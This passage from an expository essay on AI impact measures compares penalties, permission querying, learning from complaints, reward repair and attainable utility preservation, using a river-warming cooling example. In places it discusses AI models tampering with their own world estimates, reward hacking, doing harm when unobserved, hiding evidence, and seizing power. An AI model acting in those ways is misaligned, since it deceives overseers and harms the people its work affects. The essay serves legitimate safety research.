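Doing nothing may not have zero impact either. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI's start signal fails. They note that people in that world would question their estimate of how likely the failure was, and would probably try to switch the AI on again. The baseline could then include a working AI, so an AI that stayed idle could have a measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest possible ways to handle this but don't work them out.

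A list of world variables counts a subagent's effects as well as the AI's own, and it may also hold up better against a powerful AI. Naiff and Goel think that gaining power weakens this measure less than it weakens one based on reachability. A powerful agent can take drastic action and still reach every state it could reach before, but to avoid a penalty based on world variables, it must also hold billions of them in place.

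### The AI's own estimates

The AI estimates R itself, so nobody has to measure the billions of variables. This makes the proposal practical, but the operators have no independent figure to compare with the AI's estimate.

Naiff and Goel think an AI has even more reason to tamper with its world model than with its reward. Tampering with the reward only gets it a better score, while convincing itself that its plans have little impact would also free it to pursue its goals in the real world.

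Armstrong and Levinstein want designers to define the AI's probability estimates abstractly. If the definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can change its penalty by altering the box. They also worry that the AI works out the penalty, R, from its own beliefs, so R is not a utility function (a fixed score for outcomes). They think any goal that is not a utility function is unstable, because an agent with such a goal will try to change it.

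Unintentional errors can also add up over a long list of variables. Suppose the AI's estimates for a billion coins are each off by 0.001, and the penalty sums the apparent changes. The errors alone could add a million to the penalty, as much as the slight nudges in the earlier example. The AI might then do nothing to avoid an impact that doesn't exist, and errors in the other direction could hide a real impact.

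### What each extra variable is worth

A longer list of variables adds tripwires and can also include more of the things people value. The following calculation, which is not in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, uses their model to estimate roughly how much including more of these things helps. In the model, a robot takes resources from whatever its objective omits.

Suppose 100 attributes each start at 1, for a total value of 100. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and no attribute can fall below 0. The robot earns reward for one attribute, and m of the others are untracked. A penalty with a weight of at least 1 keeps the remaining attributes at 1.

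The robot lowers the m untracked attributes to 0, which frees m units of resources. It uses them to raise the rewarded attribute from 1 to √(1 + m). The loss in total value is

1 + m − √(1 + m)

| Untracked attributes (m) | Final level of the rewarded attribute | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 90 |
| 49 | 7.07 | 42.93 |
| 9 | 3.16 | 6.84 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each attribute the designers add to the list here reduces the loss by 0.59 to 0.95 points, and if only one is missing, the loss is less than 1% of total value. Designers who can't list everything would still have good reason to list as much as they can.

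The result changes if the one untracked attribute can become extremely bad. Suppose it can fall to −1,000. The rule about squares works only for levels of 0 or more, so suppose also that each point below 0 frees one more unit of resources. The robot frees 1 unit by lowering the attribute to 0 and another 1,000 by lowering it to −1,000. The rewarded attribute rises to √1,002, or about 31.7, and total value falls from 100 to about −870. This loss of about 970 is more than ten times the loss from tracking nothing when no attribute could fall below 0.

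In this model, attributes affect one another only by competing for resources. Real attributes are also connected in other ways, so tripwires might still help when a list of valued things leaves something out. A disease that killed millions of people would also move stock prices, so an AI that predicted the deaths would expect a penalty even if nobody had listed the disease. A tripwire would help much less with slow contamination that harmed people for generations while prices, air pressure and the other listed variables stayed within their usual range.

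## Covering features that nobody listed

A list of variables, however long, protects only what is on it and whatever tends to change with those variables. An agent could instead ask people what it may change, learn from their complaints, infer what they value from how they have kept their surroundings, or avoid changing its own abilities. None of these methods requires a designer to think of listing the river, but they differ in how much the agent must already know about it.

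### Asking before changing anything

Under an impact penalty, an agent can change an unlisted feature without incurring a penalty. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) instead describes an agent that sorts the features in its world model into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which nobody has told it about. It treats unknown features as locked until a person says it may change them.

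In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. The robot could also go in through an open door, then either move one of two boxes to reach a second door and open it, or take a longer way round the boxes to the same door. Only the user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile. Until the user tells it otherwise, the robot has to look for an even longer route that leaves the carpet, boxes and doors as they are.

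The robot plans with a linear program, a standard method for choosing many quantities at once under constraints. Here the quantities are x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The robot maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

where r is the reward. The visits have to be possible given how the world works, and x(s, a) has to be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Designers have no penalty weight to set, and no amount of reward can buy a forbidden change.

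This would protect the river in the cooling example. If the agent's world model includes the river's temperature, and the designers have released noise and electricity use but never mentioned the river or its fish, the agent runs the chillers.

A user would soon tire of questions about every unknown feature, so the algorithm works out which ones could matter:

1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
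2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The best route now moves the first box and opens the second door, so both of those are worth asking about too.
3. It locks other combinations of the features found so far and adds any new feature that the best route would change, until nothing new turns up.

The robot never asks about a third box or a third door, because no optimal route would change them. Earlier plans also let the algorithm skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four features that matter.

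If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose it can ask about one feature, and a slow but safe route is worth 0, a route over the carpet is worth 10, and a route that moves a box is worth 8. The robot asks about the carpet, because its regret is then at most 8, which happens if the carpet is locked and the box was free. Asking about the box could leave it with a regret of 10, if the box is locked and the carpet was free.

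Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search for the best question and needed much less computation. A simpler method that added features greedily did well when the robot could ask about only one or two features, but did worse than their algorithm when many features mattered and the robot could ask about several of them.

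The 2018 agent already knows one safe plan and asks questions to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a known safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If it proves that none exists, it stops and tells the user.

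The number of questions the robot needs to ask depends on their order. In one example, both possible routes change feature 1, and one also changes feature 2 while the other changes feature 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the others have a 60% chance each. A robot that starts with the features most likely to be free asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it asks 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. With 14 carpets on the grid, finding the best order took about 41 seconds of computation per question, while two rules that needed much less computation led to nearly as few questions.

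Both papers give the robot its list of features. The 2018 agent knows the complete model of its world, and the 2020 paper also assumes the user understands the features. If the river is missing from the model, the agent can't lock it or ask about it, and any effect on the river is hidden again.

A fuller model would include the river, but also many things the agent cannot help changing, such as air currents. If the agent didn't know whether it was allowed to change air currents, it would have to get permission for every plan or do nothing. Designers would presumably permit all changes to the air, which might include adding a poisonous gas. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features, such as all the boxes in a building, but only when every feature in the group is certain to have the same status.

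The user's answer can also be wrong, for example when the question doesn't mention the effect. A user who is asked "May I warm the river by 15 degrees?" will probably think of the fish, but may not if the question is "May I open valve 7?"

### Learning from complaints

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects. People report harm, with a larger penalty for worse harm, and the agent learns from these reports which actions to avoid. It then looks for the least harmful plan among those that do almost as well on the task as the best one. The designer decides how much worse a plan may do, an allowance called the slack.

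*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Suppose the route over the rug takes 10 minutes and the route round it takes 12. If the robot's slack allows only 1 extra minute, it keeps dirtying the rug however many complaints it receives, but with a slack of 2 minutes it goes round. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend it where side effects could be a safety risk.

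The robot does not even need rugs in its world model. If the rug always lies in the same place, the robot can learn not to push boxes there, using the location as a proxy for the rug. But if someone moves the rug, the robot will protect a bare patch of floor and dirty the rug in its new place.

Complaints also come after the damage, and only if someone notices it. The fish would be dead before the first report, and there would be no report if nobody checked the river.

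Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have also proposed environment shaping, in which a person rearranges the surroundings to reduce the agent's side effects while the agent remains unaware of them. For instance, the owner could roll up the rug. This can protect something entirely missing from the agent's world model, but the owner has to know it is at risk and be able to protect it.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

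*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from 2025, has people compare whole courses of behaviour. It starts with a flawed reward and adds a correction g:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state after the action. In each round, a person compares the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system, and a neural network learns g from these choices.

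When the flawed reward ranks two courses of behaviour in the wrong order, g could raise the score of the better one or lower the score of the worse one. The training favours lowering, on the assumption that flawed rewards usually score some behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes where the original reward's ranking already matches the person's. On a set of reward-hacking tests, the method did at least as well as the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

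Nobody has to name the feature that the original reward left out. In the cooling example with μ at 1, the river plan scores 8 and the chillers score 6. A person who sees the dead fish prefers the chillers, so g has to lower the river plan's score by more than 2 points relative to the chillers. It can do this by lowering the reward for opening the river valve, even if the state description omits the river.

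But g can depend only on what the agent records about states and actions. Suppose the valve sometimes leads to the river and sometimes to a harmless cooling pond, and the state description doesn't show which. Both uses then get the same correction. Pumping the hot water into a stream that feeds the river is a different action, so it may get no correction until someone objects to that too. Armstrong's idea of learning the general rule behind a set of patches would run into the same difficulty, because the agent cannot represent a rule about the river.

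The comparison also depends on what the person sees. If the recording shows only the building, the person has no reason to reject the river plan.

### Noticing that something is missing

A person's corrections can show that a list of features is incomplete. Suppose a cleaning robot tracks only dirt and battery charge, and its owner keeps steering it away from a dirty corner beside its charger. No way of weighing dirt against charge explains this, so the corrections are evidence that something else matters. They don't reveal what it is, which in this case is a cat asleep in the corner.

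In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) go further and identify the missing feature from the mistakes a person or agent makes. Their method assumes that mistakes come either from blind spots, which are features the actor can't observe, or from noise, such as carelessness. It then calculates which combination of the two best explains the actor's record.

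In one test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could see only where an object was, not its colour. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct description of what the agent could see. It was worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random, with 40% as the most likely rate. In a second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where Ramakrishnan and colleagues had made the salt and sugar look alike. The method could distinguish the resulting mistakes from ordinary forgetfulness.

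The observer in these tests already had the full list of features and knew the best way to do the task. A method like this could reveal that an agent can't see the river if the observer knows about the river. It would not find a feature that the observer had also overlooked.

Language models could help find features that nobody listed, since their training text covers much of what usually goes wrong. If a model were given the plan to dump hot water in a river, its output would very probably mention the fish. Designers could use a model to draft a list of features, and the agent could ask people about each one. This should work less well for new harms than for those that many people have written about. Someone would also have to find a way to measure or predict each feature before adding it to a penalty.

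### Preferences in the starting state

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could learn what people want without asking them. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and infers their preferences from how the agent finds those surroundings.

Suppose a vase stands in a hallway that people have crossed 100 times. If they didn't care about the vase and had a 2% chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would survive only about 13% of the time. If they took care to walk round it, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore about 7.5 times as likely if people care about it, so seeing it intact gives the agent evidence that they do before it acts.

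The calculation needs a model of how the world works. An agent that didn't know vases can break would learn nothing from seeing an unbroken one. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out this requirement, and their survey lists the method as suited to side effects the agent can observe.

The method also works only for things that people could easily have disturbed. If nobody in the town had the means to warm the river by 15 degrees, the river would be cold whether or not anyone cared, so the agent can't infer their preferences from its temperature. The agent might learn more from indirect evidence, such as a well-kept fishing pier. This weakness grows with the agent's abilities, because a more capable agent can change more things that people never had to work to preserve.

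### Measuring abilities instead of features

Attainable utility preservation seems to avoid the problem of choosing features, because it penalizes changes in what the agent can do. In a simple form, the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. No feature of the world appears in the formula, although the agent needs a world model to estimate each Q.

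In the cooling example, the penalty could register harm to the river even if nobody had listed its temperature. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to supply the town with drinking water, and warm water is harder to make safe. The table gives made-up values of Q after each action.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Run the chillers | Warm the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the building lit | 10 | 9.7 | 10 |
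| Deliver parcels | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Supply drinking water | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total penalty before weighting | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

With task rewards of 10 for the chillers and 9 for the river, the agent prefers the chillers at every penalty weight. A goal that doesn't mention the river's temperature or its fish still gives the river some protection.

Krakovna and colleagues later derived a similar penalty from the idea that people may want the agent to do other things afterwards. Krakovna explained on AXRP that breaking a vase matters because someone might later ask the agent to put flowers in it. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. It therefore has no reason to stop a person from eating the last piece of sushi.

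The SafeLife experiments by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli are the best evidence that measuring abilities can protect something nobody singled out. On one task, the penalty prevented most of the damage to green patterns, even though the researchers had not designed its auxiliary goal to protect them.

The agent observed the green cells, however, so the experiment tested a feature that nobody had marked as valuable, not one missing from the state description. The protection also largely disappeared on that task, but not on another, when the auxiliary goal came from a random projection instead of a trained network.

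On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna called the SafeLife results encouraging and wanted to see the method tested in an environment more like a real room, where the agent can't observe everything. Such an environment would be a better test for hidden effects.

### Whether the goals are a state description

Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. Losing your keys or your sight, or failing a crucial exam, matters because of what you can no longer do, even though it changes little about which objects exist.

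A measure of reachable states can also overstate impact. Turner imagines rotating a vast shell of distant stars that nobody can ever reach. The measure would treat this as an enormous impact, although it makes almost no difference to anyone. A measure of abilities would rate the ruin of the Earth as far more important than the rotation of the stars.

Filan replied that choosing auxiliary goals effectively defines a representation, and that if that representation differs too much from the one people use, the penalty will either block everything useful or fail to prevent harm. Turner asked for a central example, and Filan said he didn't have one.

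In the cooling example, if the designers leave out the drinking-water goal, the chillers still have a penalty of 0.5 before weighting, but the river plan has a penalty of 0. The agent then warms the river at any weight above 2. The river is again an untracked feature, even though the formula tracks only abilities.

Turner concedes that something has to change physically for an event to matter, and that the agent's description of the world can't be so crude that it treats everything as a single state. But Turner considers the description good enough "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly say that methods based on auxiliary goals or future tasks assume an adequate state description, so these methods do not directly apply when the agent's description doesn't match its environment.

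Turner's main point still holds despite this concession, because two physically similar events can matter very differently. But the concession also means that measuring abilities does not by itself prevent hidden effects. If the world model cannot predict that the river will warm, the agent's estimates of Q will not change, even if drinking water is on the list of goals.

Turner's stronger hope was that the choice of goals would hardly matter for an advanced agent. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so an agent that seized them would improve its ability to pursue even a random set of goals and would receive a large penalty. Turner also suggested using a single auxiliary goal, remaining switched on.

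This could heavily penalize a takeover without protecting the river, because killing fish gives the agent little power. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, made the related point that the method seems to aim at preventing catastrophes, so an agent that is safe only because of it might still do too much ordinary harm to be trusted with ordinary jobs.

Krakovna had a different worry, that most random goals would depend mainly on irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules, and that the penalty would too. She agreed that the worry does not apply to the goal of remaining switched on.

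That goal could still register harm indirectly. If people would respond to dead fish by shutting the agent down, killing fish changes its chances of staying on and so adds to the penalty. Turner expected such an agent to be very careful about anything people might disapprove of, but acknowledged that it might still do small amounts of harm when it was almost certain nobody would find out. This indirect penalty offers no protection against an effect that is hidden from people as well as from the measure.

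Measuring people's abilities instead of the agent's would bring the penalty closer to what matters, but it has a similar problem. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* distinguished what people can achieve from what they expect to be able to achieve. An AI that preserved only their expectations could kill the fish and hide the evidence. Turner replied that the formulas were not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective, and that the practical method tries to avoid this by penalizing the agent for taking power away from people.

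### Whether this is easier than learning values

If designers have to choose features or goals that reflect what people care about, they might do better to teach the agent human values directly. Filan suspected that choosing the right representation would take human input similar to what value learning needs, in which case designers could use value learning and drop the impact penalty. He called this more of an impression than a belief, and could not convince himself that no good method exists.

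Krakovna agrees that a useful impact measure has to include some information about human preferences. On AXRP, she credited this view to Rohin Shah and mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might if it is special in some way. A measure without information about what people wanted from the bucket could not distinguish the two cases.

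She still expects an impact measure to need less input than learning values in full. Designers might choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on generalization for the rest. She also saw Shah and colleagues' method as a way to use the starting state to learn what is effectively an impact measure, without human input.

She also suggests reusing the features an agent learns while doing its job. A household robot that handles objects all day will probably come to represent vases and their colours in its network, and an impact measure could use those representations. This seems promising for vases, but a robot that only cools a building is much less likely to learn to represent fish.

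Krakovna was not certain that any of this would be easier than value learning in general. But she thought that keeping the low-impact part of the reward separate might make the result easier for people to interpret.

The strongest argument for using auxiliary goals came from a commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, who pointed out that an agent optimizing slightly wrong values might cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals need not cause one. The agent is not trying to achieve those goals, only to avoid changing its ability to achieve them. Turner agreed.

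The cooling example shows how large this margin can be. Suppose the designers give the drinking-water goal a weight w and the other two goals a weight of 1. Before multiplying by the overall weight μ, the penalty is 3w for the river plan and 0.5 for the chillers. As long as w is at least 1/6, the agent prefers the chillers at every μ, so the designers could undervalue drinking water sixfold and the agent still wouldn't warm the river. If w is 0.1, the agent warms the river once μ passes 5. If nobody thinks of drinking water, w is 0 and the agent warms the river at any μ above 2.
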